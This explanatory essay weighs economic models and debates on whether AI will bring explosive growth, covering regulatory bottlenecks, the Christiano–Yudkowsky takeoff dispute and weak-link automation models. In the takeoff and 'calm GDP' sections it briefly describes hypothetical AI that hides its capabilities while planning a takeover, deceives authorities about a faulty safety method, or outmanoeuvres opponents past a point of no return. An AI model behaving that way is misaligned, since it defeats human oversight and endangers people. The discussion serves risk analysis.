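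Many jobs also involve physical work, and Erdil and Besiroglu mention industrial robots at about $100,000 each. If every $15,000 digital worker needed one, growth would be about 7% even if the equipment never wore out. In their appendix, a lag of about three years between saving money and having working equipment reduces growth to 62% of what it would otherwise be. They think this effect is small enough to ignore. It is small compared with the uncertainty about costs, but it would cut 30% growth to less than 19%.

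The model therefore supports much faster growth more strongly than it supports the 30% threshold. It also assumes AI can do every job, and that the software gets as much useful work out of each calculation as the brain does. But it leaves out any technological progress the AI workers make, which would raise growth further.

### When AI improves AI

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, model that progress directly. In their model, several kinds of research can make one another more productive. For example, better chips let companies run more AI researchers, who can design better chips. Higher output also pays for more research, which raises output further. The paper calls growth "explosive" when the growth rate keeps rising, even if it is still well below 30%.

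A simplified version of their condition looks at effective computing power, meaning the number of computers multiplied by how fast they are and how efficiently the software uses them. For each area of the economy, *f* is the share of tasks that AI does. The return, *r*, is the percentage by which effective computing power eventually rises when 1% more work goes into that area. Growth accelerates if the values of *f* × *r* for all the areas add up to more than 1. The paper's thresholds are consistent with roughly these returns:

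| Area | How it adds computing power | *r* |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware research | Faster chips for the same money | 5 |
| Software research | More work from the same chips | 1 |
| Other research | Higher output, which buys more computers | 0.5 |
| Making goods and services | Higher output, which buys more computers | 1 |

Hardware has by far the highest return, 5, because chip research has kept producing gains. Bloom's team's estimates for computer chips imply the same figure. If AI does 20% of hardware research and nothing else, the sum is 0.2 × 5, or exactly 1. If it does 17% of both hardware and software research, the sum is 0.17 × 6, or about 1. If it does 13% of the work everywhere, the sum is 0.13 × 7.5, also about 1. In each case, any more automation makes growth accelerate.

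Davidson and colleagues also simulate a future in which AI does all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors. When they calibrate the model to trends in AI progress, output becomes infinite within six years. In the simplified condition, software contributes 1 and the other areas about 0.3, so the sum passes the threshold only because of the modest automation elsewhere. The result depends heavily on the return to software research. If that were 0.6 instead of 1, the sum would be about 0.9 and progress would gradually slow.

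An economy just past a threshold of 13 to 20% would accelerate very slowly. The simple calculation also assumes an elasticity of substitution of 1 between tasks. With a lower elasticity, the tasks left to people would increasingly hold back research. Davidson and colleagues find that such bottlenecks do not overturn their result if automation advances fast enough. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about software. In its model, how much research speeds up as software improves depends on the weaker of two effects: the growth in effective computing power and the shrinking share of tasks that only people can do.

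Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, tried to measure whether AI research has passed the point where it keeps accelerating on its own. They used the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI into one scale. They estimate that to reach that point, each extra point on the index would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive. Based on a rough calculation from how much AI engineers' work has sped up, the actual gain has been about 9% per index point since coding agents came out, though it has been rising. The 15% measures productivity gain per index point, so it is not comparable with the 13% of tasks in the other paper.

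If AI took over all AI research, software could improve very quickly. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), the first doubling of AI software quality takes 4.5 months, and each later one takes 24% less time than the one before. After about 17 months, progress is more than ten times as fast as at the start.

But better AI software does not raise GDP by itself. In the simplified version of the 2026 growth model, if AI does only 5% of the work outside software research, output grows about 7% as fast as effective computing power. For output to grow 30% in a year, effective computing power would have to rise about 35-fold. Cunningham and colleagues similarly distinguish narrow abilities, such as making AI code more efficient, from the broad abilities that most jobs require. The narrow abilities could improve quickly while the economy changed much less.

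### Knife edges and infinite output

In *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2023), the economist Sam Hammond criticises both Davidson's report and Erdil and Besiroglu's review. He expects AI to speed up growth, perhaps dramatically, but not to keep it at 30%. One of his objections is that the models' results depend too heavily on the exact exponent on capital. Growth from investment alone eventually fades if the exponent is slightly below 1, but output becomes infinite if it is slightly above 1.

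This applies to the digital workforce model, in which the exponents add up to exactly 1, but a small shortfall would take a long time to matter. If they added up to 0.95, growth would still be at about 80% of its original rate after the capital stock had grown a hundredfold. The model with ideas needs only an exponent above 0.68. Davidson responds that steady exponential growth is the real knife edge. In most models that try to explain technological progress, the growth rate stays constant only if some number takes exactly the right value, and otherwise growth speeds up or dies away.

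Hammond also expects the return to research to fall from 0.32 towards zero without a major breakthrough. Bloom's team found that research productivity in the United States halves every 13 years. The 0.32 already includes that decline, so ideas becoming harder to find at the current rate would not stop the acceleration, though a steeper decline might. Nobody has data on what happens to the return when the number of researchers grows a thousandfold, so the digital workforce model, which needs no new ideas, is the safer basis for expecting growth to rise.

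Some critics reject any model that predicts infinite output, because infinite output is impossible. Davidson replies that a model can be useful up to the point where it breaks down. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) explains that predicting infinite output requires growth to compound infinitely many times in a finite period. Kremer's ever-shorter doubling times meet that requirement. If each new generation of AI takes at least a month to develop, output can still grow extraordinarily fast, but it never becomes infinite. A minimum time for building chip factories would have the same effect. These limits rule out the six-year singularity as a literal forecast, but they still allow a period of very fast growth.

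### Models far outside their data

In his debate with Besiroglu in *The Great Inflection?*, the economist Matt Clancy raises a broader worry about economic models. He points out that growth of 20% a year for a decade would fit about 90 years of ordinary progress into ten. Economists simplify their models in ways that do little harm for the economy they know, but nobody can tell which of those simplifications would matter at ten times the usual speed.

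Clancy also points to the steady 2% growth of the last century, during which machines took over much of the work of dockers, assembly workers and clerks who calculated by hand. Richer economies had more money and more reason to automate what was left, yet growth did not speed up. Besiroglu replies that earlier machines each automated a small part of production and often required costly changes everywhere else. AI as capable as a person could take over many tasks at once, and companies can expand computing power much faster than they can train engineers. Both agree that explosive growth would need automation to speed up greatly or become complete. Clancy put the chance of explosive growth at 10 to 20% once AI can do most or all human tasks, and Besiroglu put it at 65%.

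The models that predict explosive growth share many assumptions, so their number is weaker evidence than it seems. *Second wave endogenous growth models and automation* notes that forecasts of AI's effects in the effective altruism community have almost always used semi-endogenous models, in which ideas get harder to find and lasting growth requires ever more researchers. Results also depend on what a modeller assumes about AI. Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, report that Epoch AI's own model of automation produced surges in growth more easily than expected. They contrast such results with the economist Daron Acemoglu's forecast that AI will add less than 2% to American GDP over ten years.

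### Whether gains in one firm add up, and who would buy the output

Hammond's objection about aggregation is that one firm can have increasing returns even if the whole economy does not. The more pizza a pizzeria sells, the more it can spend on better ways to make pizza, so its productivity keeps rising. But customers eventually have enough pizza and want hamburgers, and ideas about pizza may not help anyone make those. In the rival growth models that Hammond prefers, a larger economy has more products, so research effort spreads out over them and progress on each is no faster than before.

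Davidson considered a model of this kind, in which new firms appear at just the rate needed to keep growth steady. It implies that the number of firms grows faster than the population, which is hard to reconcile with the rise of very large companies. But the general point is good, and it weakens the argument that more AI researchers must mean ever-faster growth. It weakens the digital workforce model less, because an AI that could do any job could switch from pizza to hamburgers as easily as a cook can, and doubling the workers and equipment in both trades would still roughly double output.

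Hammond's other main objection is that demand would limit growth. Output adds to GDP only if someone wants it, and even the rich have just 24 hours a day to consume. The comedian Jay Leno owns many more cars than he can use. If the owners of AI spent all their income on building more capital, Hammond argues, production would outrun consumption and profits would collapse, as happened with China's empty housing developments.

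Erdil and Besiroglu reply that giving everyone the living standards of their country's richest residents would multiply output many times over without any new technology. Raising average income worldwide to the American level would also multiply output by about four to six, depending on how one compares prices, which would take five to seven years at 30% annual growth. Demand is therefore unlikely to prevent a few years of explosive growth, provided that poorer people receive enough of the income to buy what AI produces. It could well stop such growth from lasting for decades.

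### Where the law would enter

None of the growth equations includes legal limits on AI, such as medical licensing or planning permission for data centres. In the model of the digital workforce, AI can take any job as soon as it is capable and cheap enough, and the savings go straight into more AI. Erdil and Besiroglu's verdict on regulation comes from a separate discussion, not from the models.

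In the 2026 model, one could represent a legal ban as a lower share of tasks done by AI. A ban on AI in chip design would matter most for acceleration, because hardware research has the highest return. Rules that kept AI out of hospitals, schools and building sites would barely affect progress in software and chips, which can accelerate with only 17% of their own research automated. They would, however, affect how much that progress added to GDP. If AI did none of the work outside computing research, computing power could grow explosively while the rest of the economy grew at its usual rate.

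## The case that regulation will hold growth back

In *Heretical thoughts on AI*, published in January 2023, the economist Eli Dourado warned of something close to an economy in which computing grows rapidly while everything else grows at its usual rate. He already used an AI coding assistant and expected the models to keep improving. But he thought that land-use rules, permits, lawsuits and bad organisation limit the largest parts of the American economy, and that better software does little about any of them.

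Dourado's precedent was the computer. In 1987 Robert Solow joked that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics, and Dourado thinks the joke still holds. American total factor productivity grew quickly for about a decade after 1995 but has grown slowly since, which makes the smartphone years the most stagnant in a century by this measure. Yet Dourado could not imagine doing research without Google and Wikipedia, so he concluded that an invention can transform how people work without raising productivity growth in the statistics.

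### Housing, energy, transport and health

Dourado examined the economy sector by sector, because a technology must improve some large sectors to raise total output by much.

Dourado thinks land-use policy is the main reason housing is expensive in large cities. Residents and politicians fight over it locally and in person, and he did not see how AI could change the outcome. He had once expected the internet to undercut estate agents, but in 2023 they still took nearly 6% of the price of most American homes. He also doubted that construction robots would pay for themselves, an objection about cost and capability rather than law.

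The main obstacle in energy is getting permission to build. A company that wants to put up a wind farm, a nuclear plant, a pipeline or a transmission line can expect years of paperwork, public opposition and lawsuits. Sensors now guide drilling in shale fields, engineers use software to design better turbines, and AI might find new battery materials. Dourado worries that these advances will add little to growth while the projects that would use them wait for approval.

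For transport, he lists rules and failures that have nothing to do with computing. Supersonic flight over the United States had been illegal for 50 years. The Biden administration opposed letting freight trains run with even one fewer crew member. The Jones Act of 1920 requires ships that carry goods between American ports to be American-built. Subways are unusually expensive to build in English-speaking countries, and the United States has not managed to build high-speed rail. Ride-hailing is his one clear case of smartphones creating something new.

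Dourado sees many uses for AI in health care but expects doctors and hospitals to adopt them slowly. Patients got a modest telemedicine service only because of a pandemic. The biggest gain would come from cheaper drug development, because a few pills can sometimes replace an operation by highly trained specialists. But the cost of clinical trials has risen from $10,000 to $500,000 per patient, according to figures he takes from the medical news site STAT.

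The shares in this table are approximate figures for the mid-2020s. They measure value added, which is the value of what an industry produces minus what it buys from other industries.

| Sector | Share of US GDP | Main obstacle, according to Dourado | What kind of obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Housing (real estate and construction) | 18% | Limits on what people may build | Law, backed by local politics |
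| Health | 8% | Cost of clinical trials | Mostly industry dysfunction |
| Transport | 3 to 4% | Bans, crew rules, costly public projects | Law and poor public management |
| Energy (mining, oil, gas and utilities) | 3% | Permits, lawsuits and opposition | Law and local politics |

Together these sectors make up about a third of the economy. The health figure would be about 18% if it covered all health spending, including drugs and insurance.

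Dourado was sure that AI would disrupt one industry, media. Nobody needs a permit to publish, and the First Amendment protects publishers. But media is perhaps 2% of world output, so doubling it would add 2% once, less than the world economy grows in an ordinary year. People also already have plenty to watch. Dourado guessed that he had a million times as much content available as in the late 1980s, when he was a child in Portugal with two television channels, and he was not sure that another millionfold increase would change his life at all.

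### Which of these obstacles are laws

Only some of this is regulation. Zoning, energy permits, the supersonic ban and the Jones Act are sector regulation, which a legislature or an agency could repeal. In June 2025, President Trump ordered the aviation regulator to lift the supersonic ban. Zoning is harder to remove because many homeowners vote for politicians who keep it.

Estate agents' fees owe more to the industry's own practices than to regulation. In October 2023 a jury found that the National Association of Realtors and several brokerages had conspired to keep commissions high, so in that case the law was being used against the obstacle. Dourado also attributes most of the rise in trial costs to industry dysfunction rather than to the drug regulator, but the two causes are hard to separate, since a company that fears rejection may collect far more data than the rules require.

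AI could do more to overcome bad organisation than legal bans. A drug company could use it to find patients, check data and write reports without any change in the law, but however capable AI becomes, it won't let a builder put flats where the zoning code allows only houses. Dourado's case is therefore stronger for housing than for health.

### Where the argument is strong and where it is weak

Dourado's conclusion, that stagnation will continue without political reform however good AI becomes, depends on four premises:

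1. The sectors he names are a large part of the economy.
2. Rules and politics, more than technology, limit what those sectors produce.
3. AI will not loosen those limits.
4. Growth in the rest of the economy cannot make up for them.

Slow growth in a third of GDP is not enough by itself to keep total growth low. If the four sectors grew by 2% a year and AI raised growth in the other two-thirds to 30%, the whole economy would at first grow by about 21% a year, a rate that doubles output in less than four years. Dourado's case therefore also depends on something holding back the rest of the economy.

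Growth in other sectors could also be held back, for two reasons. They have restrictions of their own, such as licensing in law and teaching and public budgets in government. They also need what the four sectors supply. A robot factory, for example, needs a site, a power connection and freight. Energy is only about 3% of GDP, but most of the other 97% would stop without it, so its share of GDP is a poor measure of the damage a shortage could do. The four sectors would also take up a growing share of spending as other things became cheaper, which would pull total growth down over time. That would happen with any sector that improves slowly, whether or not regulation is the cause.

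The premise that rules are the main limit on growth has stronger support in some areas, such as zoning, where the measured costs are large. But Dourado infers much of it from the weak productivity of the computer age, which has other possible causes. Computers automated only a small part of most jobs, ideas have become harder to find, and GDP leaves out most of the value of free services such as Wikipedia. Dourado attributes the productivity surge after 1995 to trade with China, while many economists attribute much of it to computers. If those economists are right, information technology raised productivity for a decade under much the same zoning and permit rules.

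He recalls that as a teenager he streamed a clip of a surfer at about one frame per second and decided that online video would never work. He was wrong, but he says he would have been right to predict that it would not contribute meaningfully to economic growth. The story supports his case only if the benefit would have shown up in growth statistics, and a free video that replaces a paid film can even lower measured output.

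A later piece, excerpted in *How to Escape the Productivity Slump* (Economist Writing Every Day, 2026), makes the same diagnosis. It blames the slowdown at least partly on policy choices and argues that the difficulty is letting ideas spread, not producing them. It puts the potential gain at one or two extra percentage points of productivity growth a year, which would make a huge difference over a few decades but is far short of explosive growth.

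Whether the stagnation has continued is unclear. According to Fortune (2026), the Stanford economist Erik Brynjolfsson estimates that American productivity rose by about 2.7% in 2025, against an average of 1.4% over the previous decade, and thinks earlier investment in AI has begun to pay off. A commentary in the Taipei Times (2026) argues for a measure from the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco that removes the effect of working people and machines harder. On that measure, labour productivity grew by only 0.2% over the year. One year of data can't settle the matter, and even growth of 2.7% would be a recovery from stagnation rather than explosive growth.

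### Whether a new industry could grow large enough alone

Some of Dourado's readers replied that AI does not need to improve housing or hospitals if it creates enough demand for something else, usually suggesting semiconductors. People might want AI tutors, therapists and assistants, all of which run on chips, and few rules limit how many chips a company may make.

A small industry can raise the growth rate of the whole economy if it grows fast enough for long enough. An industry's contribution to growth is roughly its share of output multiplied by its growth rate. Chip sales were worth about 0.5% of world output when Dourado wrote, so growth of 30% a year would have added only 0.15 percentage points to world growth. But if the rest of the economy grows by 3% a year and the chip industry keeps growing by 30%, it reaches a tenth of output after about 13 years and then adds 3 points a year,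 roughly doubling the world's growth rate. If the chip industry instead doubles every year, it adds 3 points after less than three years.

*Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) estimates that technology industries contributed 0.5 percentage points to US GDP growth in the first quarter of 2025 and 0.7 in the second, or about 40% of growth in that half-year. The estimate is based on the industries' value added, which includes what they sell as well as what other companies invest in them. Their share was high partly because total growth was low, averaging about 1.6% at an annual rate. The figures cover information technology in general, so AI's own contribution is smaller.

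The chip industry still depends partly on Dourado's other sectors. Data centres are buildings, and they need a great deal of electricity. If permitting delays power stations and transmission lines, it delays AI too. Companies can move to places that approve projects quickly, or use solar panels and batteries, which keep getting cheaper. A new industry could therefore make up for stagnation in housing, but probably not for worldwide stagnation in energy.

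### Whether AI could loosen the rules

AI can read statutes and draft applications, so it should make compliance cheaper. How much time that saves depends on who is causing the delay. Suppose a power line takes five years to approve: one for the developer to prepare documents and four for the agency and the courts. If AI eliminated the developer's year, approval would still take four years. To save much more, the agency would have to use AI as well, and legislators would have to shorten the legal periods for comments and appeals.

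Opponents of the line can use the same tools. A residents' group that could once afford one lawsuit might file ten, each with hundreds of pages of plausible objections. One successful objection can stop a project, so the developer has to defeat them all, and cheaper legal work could even slow construction.

Lobbying has the same problem, though AI might do more there than prepare paperwork. In a 2021 online discussion, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky imagined someone using a language model to persuade voters and politicians to open borders and permit more housing, which could double world output in four years. He offered this as science fiction, not a forecast. But in his scenario, fairly crude AI raises growth enormously by getting laws changed, without doing any of the building.

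A more ordinary reply to Dourado is that rules would give way once the gains became large enough. If two countries started out equally rich and one grew by 20% a year while the other grew by 3%, the first would be more than four and a half times as rich after a decade. Voters and generals in the slower country would notice the gap and would probably push for looser rules. A drug that cured obesity would probably also put intense pressure on the regulator to approve it.

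Yudkowsky doubts that governments will allow growth just because the gains would be large, since they already refuse some large gains. Many economists think that free migration would greatly raise world output, yet every rich country restricts it. He also complained that the American drug regulator kept to its "leisurely pace" during the Covid pandemic. But the pandemic is not very good evidence for his view, because regulators authorised the first vaccines within a year, when vaccines had usually taken about ten. Migration is also an imperfect comparison, because most of the gains would go to foreigners who cannot vote for it.

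If rules prevent fast growth everywhere, though, no country will see a neighbour pulling ahead and feel pressure to loosen its own rules. Large gains are most likely to weaken the rules if AI first produces fast growth in a lightly regulated place or industry.

### Which doubling would come first

Dourado's argument became part of an older dispute about the order in which growth would speed up. Paul Christiano, whose list of doubling times appears earlier, predicted in 2018 that world output would double over some complete period of four years before it first doubled in a single year. Likewise, it would double in eight years before it doubled in two. These doubling times correspond to the following growth rates:

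| Years to double | Annual growth |
|---|---|
| 8 | 9% |
| 4 | 19% |
| 2 | 41% |
| 1 | 100% |

Christiano proposed this as a definition of "slow takeoff", where a takeoff is the period in which AI goes from having a small influence on the world to an overwhelming one. The word "slow" can mislead, because a slow takeoff in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* lasts decades or centuries, as AI Impacts points out. In Christiano's version, the economy could go from 3% growth to 100% within about ten years.

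Christiano argued that before anyone builds an extremely capable AI, someone will build a slightly worse one that is already very valuable. Companies will sell it, output will rise, and investors will fund the next improvement. He still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*.

Yudkowsky, who expects advanced AI to kill everyone, rejected the forecast. In his September 2021 discussion with Christiano, published as a transcript, he expected the world economy to keep growing at about 5% a year until an AI suddenly destroyed humanity. Part of his case is that capability can jump, as it did between chimpanzees and humans, and that an AI able to improve itself might go from mediocre to overwhelming in days. An AI planning a takeover might also hide what it could do, which would keep its most valuable abilities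 out of the economy.

Much of the rest of the argument is about law. Yudkowsky said scientists could already design a vaccine in a day but then spent years getting permission to sell it. He also said that the costs of aircraft and medical technology were mainly regulatory, and that building houses was "illegal anyways". If so, an AI that designed the vaccine in an hour, or the aircraft for free, would add little to output. He asked Christiano where a general AI revolution could happen unless the AI was powerful enough to overthrow governments. Astral Codex Ten reports that Yudkowsky seriously thought AI might destroy the world before the average person could buy a self-driving car. Robotaxis have since begun carrying paying passengers in several cities, but ordinary buyers still can't get a car that drives itself everywhere.

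Christiano answered by listing factories, solar panels, robots, semiconductors, mining equipment, power lines and everything that goes into a data centre. He added that "factories" covers a thousand different things. Some jurisdictions might refuse to build, but he thought it unlikely that all of them would. Yudkowsky replied that the whole developed world rejects open borders, and that regulators in different countries make almost exactly the same mistakes.

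That is a fair description of migration policy but not of construction, since China's building boom went on while American cities argued about zoning. Christiano's argument also didn't require every industry to adopt AI. Google was then about 1% of the American economy, and he imagined it and its rivals growing to 10 to 20%, which would involve relatively few people and firms.

Yudkowsky accepted that AI could make a great deal of money in lightly regulated areas such as translation, computer code and AI companions. He compared these to Bitcoin, which became worth a trillion dollars by growing faster than regulators could stop it. But he did not think they would together double world output.

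Christiano and Yudkowsky found it hard to agree on a bet because their forecasts differed most just before the end of the world, when it would be too late for the winner to be paid. The closest they came to a test was Christiano's forecast that world output would grow by 10% in some year before any catastrophe, which it has not yet done. Yudkowsky agreed that such growth would count in Christiano's favour if AI was clearly the cause and the world was not just recovering from a pandemic.

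Investment has been closer to what Christiano expected. He spoke of hundreds of billions of dollars going into AI research, and Yudkowsky replied that bureaucratic obstacles would keep much of this from raising GDP. *Measuring the AI Economy* (Korinek and McKelvey, 2026) estimates that US spending on AI computing rose from $37 billion in 2023 to $90 billion in 2024 and $219 billion in 2025. GDP growth has stayed moderate, as Yudkowsky predicted, but regulation need not be the reason, because the 2025 spending was still less than 1% of US GDP.

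### How steady growth in AI can look sudden in GDP

Suppose ordinary output starts at 100 and grows by 3% a year. AI output starts at 0.1, triples every year, and is added to ordinary output. In the last column, laws cap AI output at 10.

| Year | AI output without a legal limit | Growth of total output | Growth with AI output limited to 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 3.2% | 3.2% |
| 2 | 0.9 | 3.6% | 3.6% |
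| 3 | 2.7 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 4 | 8.1 | 7.8% | 7.8% |
| 5 | 24.3 | 16% | 4.4% |
| 6 | 72.9 | 37% | 2.8% |
| 7 | 218.7 | 78% | 2.8% |
| 8 | 656.1 | 129% | 2.8% |

Without a limit, an economist who looked only at GDP would see nothing very unusual for three years. Three years after that, growth would be explosive. AI would have been tripling every year from the beginning, but its growth would have had little effect on GDP until AI became a noticeable share of the economy.

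Astral Codex Ten makes the same point about capability. If an AI's effective IQ tripled every year, the rise from 5 to 15 might lead to a paper in an obscure journal, while the rise from 66 to 200 would transform society.

Christiano's order narrowly holds in this example. Output more than doubles between the end of year 3 and the end of year 7, and the first calendar year in which it doubles is year 8. The order depends on how fast AI output grows, not on its starting size. If AI output multiplies by up to about 3.2 each year, a complete four-year doubling comes before the one-year doubling begins. If it quadruples each year, the one-year doubling comes first. Two people who both expect smooth AI progress could therefore disagree about which doubling comes first if one expects AI output to triple each year and the other expects it to quadruple.

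Real AI spending is growing more slowly than that. Korinek and McKelvey's figures imply that it multiplies by about 2.4 each year. If that rate continued and output kept pace with spending, the four-year doubling would come first by a comfortable margin. But Korinek and McKelvey also estimate that the quality-adjusted output of AI grew by more than 2,000% a year, or over twentyfold, because each dollar buys far more capable AI than a year earlier. They acknowledge that better scores on AI tests may not mean equally large economic gains. It is therefore unclear which growth rate the example should use.

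The simple addition also leaves out any need for human work. If AI output depended on human work, as it often does now, its growth would slow as workers became scarce. GDP would then rise more gradually, which would favour Christiano's view.

The legal limit changes the result more than any of this. Growth peaks at 7.8% and falls back to its old rate, while the amount that AI could produce keeps tripling. By year 8 the economy uses less than 2% of what AI could produce. If the limit disappeared at the start of that year and AI immediately produced all it could, output would rise nearly sixfold in one year, without any earlier four-year doubling. In practice, companies would not build robots that they could not legally use, so the jump would be smaller and slower. Still, rules that slow AI's effect on the economy make Yudkowsky's order more likely, even if AI itself improves smoothly.

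### Why calm GDP may not mean that AI is harmless

Some of Dourado's readers concluded from his argument that if regulation stops AI from changing the economy, AI might become dangerous before it becomes economically important. A very capable system could exist in a research laboratory while politicians looked at normal growth figures and saw no reason to act.

Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, had already made a broader case for this in *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds*. He is mainly concerned with the "point of no return", when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risk from AI. He argues that the AI abilities that cause this may differ from those that raise output, and may take effect sooner.

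AI might shift political power before it speeds up economic growth. It has to cost less than human workers to take over millions of jobs, but a political faction might find a single system worth running at a million dollars a day. Firms may also take many years to adopt a new technology, while Hernán Cortés, as Kokotajlo points out, needed only two to conquer Mexico.

If its developers had used a faulty safety method, an AI with bad aims might not have to conquer anything, only persuade the authorities that the method worked and that the critics were paranoid. Many respected people would probably already be saying so. Kokotajlo also considers damage done by people. Governments in a new cold war might keep their best AI secret and off the market, or AI propaganda might leave the public unable to agree on what to do.

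His historical example is European colonialism. By 1700, European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the world's oceans, but growth in world output did not rise sharply until around 1850. The people they conquered had passed the point of no return long before the statistics showed anything remarkable. The comparison is imperfect because growth had begun to rise by the 18th century, though it was still far too slow for anyone alive at the time to notice.

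In one of Kokotajlo's scenarios, AI products take several years to spread. AI is visibly advancing and many companies profit from it, but a more powerful system passes the point of no return before their robots and self-driving cars have raised world growth. Growth then goes from 3% to 300% without a period at 30%. In another scenario, the government and a technology company build a brilliant but very expensive system that quickly outmanoeuvres its opponents. Its cost and the restrictions on it limit its economic effects, so output doubles in four years before it doubles in one, as Christiano predicted, but this warning comes too late to help.

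Kokotajlo claims that the point of no return is only loosely connected to faster growth. He says it need not come first, and could coincide with faster growth or come years after it. He would rather judge a takeoff by whether small failures give warning of large ones, how many different AI systems and developers there are, whether people are alarmed, and how strange the world has become.

Regulation is only one reason why GDP growth might stay normal. In their policy brief *Where is AI in GDP statistics?* (2026), Korinek and McKelvey estimate that the American AI economy was worth about $250 billion in 2025, which is too small to move a $30 trillion economy much. Firms also use most AI output to make other products, so GDP does not count it separately. And the price of a given level of AI ability falls almost as fast as the quantity rises, according to Jack Clark's summary of their work in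 *Import AI 459* (2026). Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, cannot reconcile what AI can do with the economy staying normal. Korinek and McKelvey want statistical agencies to publish separate accounts for AI, which would show its growth whether or not it affected total GDP.

Rules that kept AI out of construction, hospitals and transport could prevent most of the growth it might bring and still leave its developers with plenty of money to make it more capable. There is a limit to how much of the economy rules could close to AI while its abilities kept growing, because developers have to pay for chips and electricity. Yudkowsky said that investment would grow rapidly only if AI could earn large profits without running into a ban. But the amount developers need is small compared with the economy. If AI's business in code, media and office work came to 1 or 2% of world output,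 it would be worth more than a trillion dollars a year, several times what American companies spent on AI computing in 2025.

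## The case that unautomated tasks will hold growth back, with or without regulation

If a country repealed every rule that Dourado blames for slow growth, AI might still be able to do only part of the work in its hospitals, building sites and power stations. People would do the rest at their usual pace. Many economists expect this to keep growth moderate for decades, even if AI becomes extraordinarily good at the tasks it can do.

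Economists call the slow tasks weak links, because a chain is only as strong as its weakest link. Kremer, whose population model appears earlier, built a theory of production on this idea and named it after the O-ring, the rubber seal that failed on the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Charles Jones (2026) notes that a desktop computer has about 100 million times as many transistors as people had in the 1970s. Economists are not 100 million times more productive, because someone still has to decide which matrix to invert, even though the computer can invert it almost instantly.

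### What free software would be worth

In a weak-link model, output combines many tasks with an elasticity of substitution below 1. The arithmetic is easiest when the elasticity is 0.5. Let *s* be one task's share of GDP, *X* the amount of that task the economy produces, and *Z* the amount of everything else, with both amounts equal to 1 at the start. Output *Y* is then given by

1/*Y* = *s*/*X* + (1 − *s*)/*Z*

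If AI makes *X* unlimited, the first term on the right disappears and output rises from 1 to 1/(1 − *s*). Software is about 2% of American GDP, so unlimited free software would multiply output by 1/0.98, a one-time gain of about 2%.

For any elasticity *σ* below 1, the multiple is (1/(1 − *s*))^(*σ*/(1 − *σ*)). Jones and his Stanford colleague Christopher Tonetti apply this formula to software and then to a much larger case, in which AI does half of all paid work at no cost. By this they mean anything a remote worker could do on a computer. Wages are about two-thirds of GDP, so half of all wages is about a third of GDP.

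| Elasticity between tasks | Gain from free software | Gain from free remote work | Gain if the displaced workers take up other human tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.9% | 19% | 48% |
| 0.5 | 2% | 50% | 100% |
| 0.75 | 6% | 240% | 370% |

The last column goes beyond their calculation, which assumes that nothing else changes. Displaced accountants would eventually find other work, and if they did it as well as the people already in those jobs, the gain at an elasticity of 0.3 would be more than twice as large. Even so, a 48% rise spread over 20 years adds only about 2% a year.

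The result depends heavily on the elasticity, which *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) sets at 0.3. Studies of how easily firms replace labour with capital mostly find values between 0.3 and 0.7. Jones and Tonetti treat these estimates as upper limits because they also include the effect of firms shifting more tasks to machines.

Computers' share of income also suggests a low elasticity. It rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% of business output in the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0%, even though computer use has spread. If the elasticity were above 1, people should have spent a growing share of their money on computing as its price fell so sharply. This is good evidence about computers as tools, but an AI that took over a task people now do would count in the model as further automation, so its effect would depend on how many tasks it took over and how quickly.

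### How much past growth came from automation

To measure that speed, Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to estimate which tasks machines had done in the past. For each industry, the tool listed 100 or more essential tasks that people could in principle do and that already existed decades ago. It then estimated how much of each task machines did in various years. By this measure, machines did 33% of the tasks in American private business in 1950, 55% in 1975, 72% in 2000 and 81% in 2023. Machines took over about 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year.

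In the model, moving a task from a worker to a machine doesn't raise productivity at first, because firms switch when the two cost the same. Productivity rises afterwards because the machine keeps improving, while people hardly do. A college graduate without a computer is probably little better at inverting matrices today than in 1950. Jones and Tonetti calculate that machines improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people at their respective tasks. Capital earned about 35% of income over the period, and 35% of 3.6 is about 1.3 points a year, enough to account for all of the 1.2% annual growth in TFP.

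They then imagined that firms had stopped giving machines new tasks in 1950, while the machines kept improving at the tasks they already did. In version 0.4 of the paper, dated 29 March 2026, this change eliminates 87% of TFP growth between 1950 and 2023. Machines would have become very good at a third of the work, but the other two-thirds would have held output back.

The 87% figure is sensitive to its assumptions. If the true rate of automation were half of ChatGPT's estimate, the measured advantage of machines would fall from 3.6 points a year to 0.1, and the calculation would no longer show that automation mattered much. With an elasticity of 0.1 instead of 0.3, the lost growth is 57%. Markus' Academy's February 2026 summary of the work, *Past Automation and Future*, put automation's share of past growth at "around half".

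### Two simulated futures

Jones and Tonetti also simulate future growth. In their model, new ideas improve machines, better machines take over more tasks, and the extra output pays for more research. Growth accelerates in both of their main scenarios.

In the first simulation, AI continues the pattern of American business since 1950. Growth in income per person rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075, a doubling time of 28 years. Income in 2060 is 13% higher than it would have been with steady growth. In the second, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, where they have improved 9.5 percentage points a year faster than people. Growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040, and income becomes infinite around 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. The real economy is already behind this second simulation, which starts in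 2020 with growth of 4.2%, a pace that American incomes have not sustained since.

Nobody knows whether machines will eventually do every task, and in the first scenario the answer makes no visible difference to growth for about 75 years. After that, growth explodes if machines can do everything, but if people must always do 3% of tasks, growth eventually falls to 0.5% a year, the rate at which Jones and Tonetti assume people improve. Spending would shift towards the tasks people still had to do as everything else became cheap, an effect economists call Baumol's cost disease.

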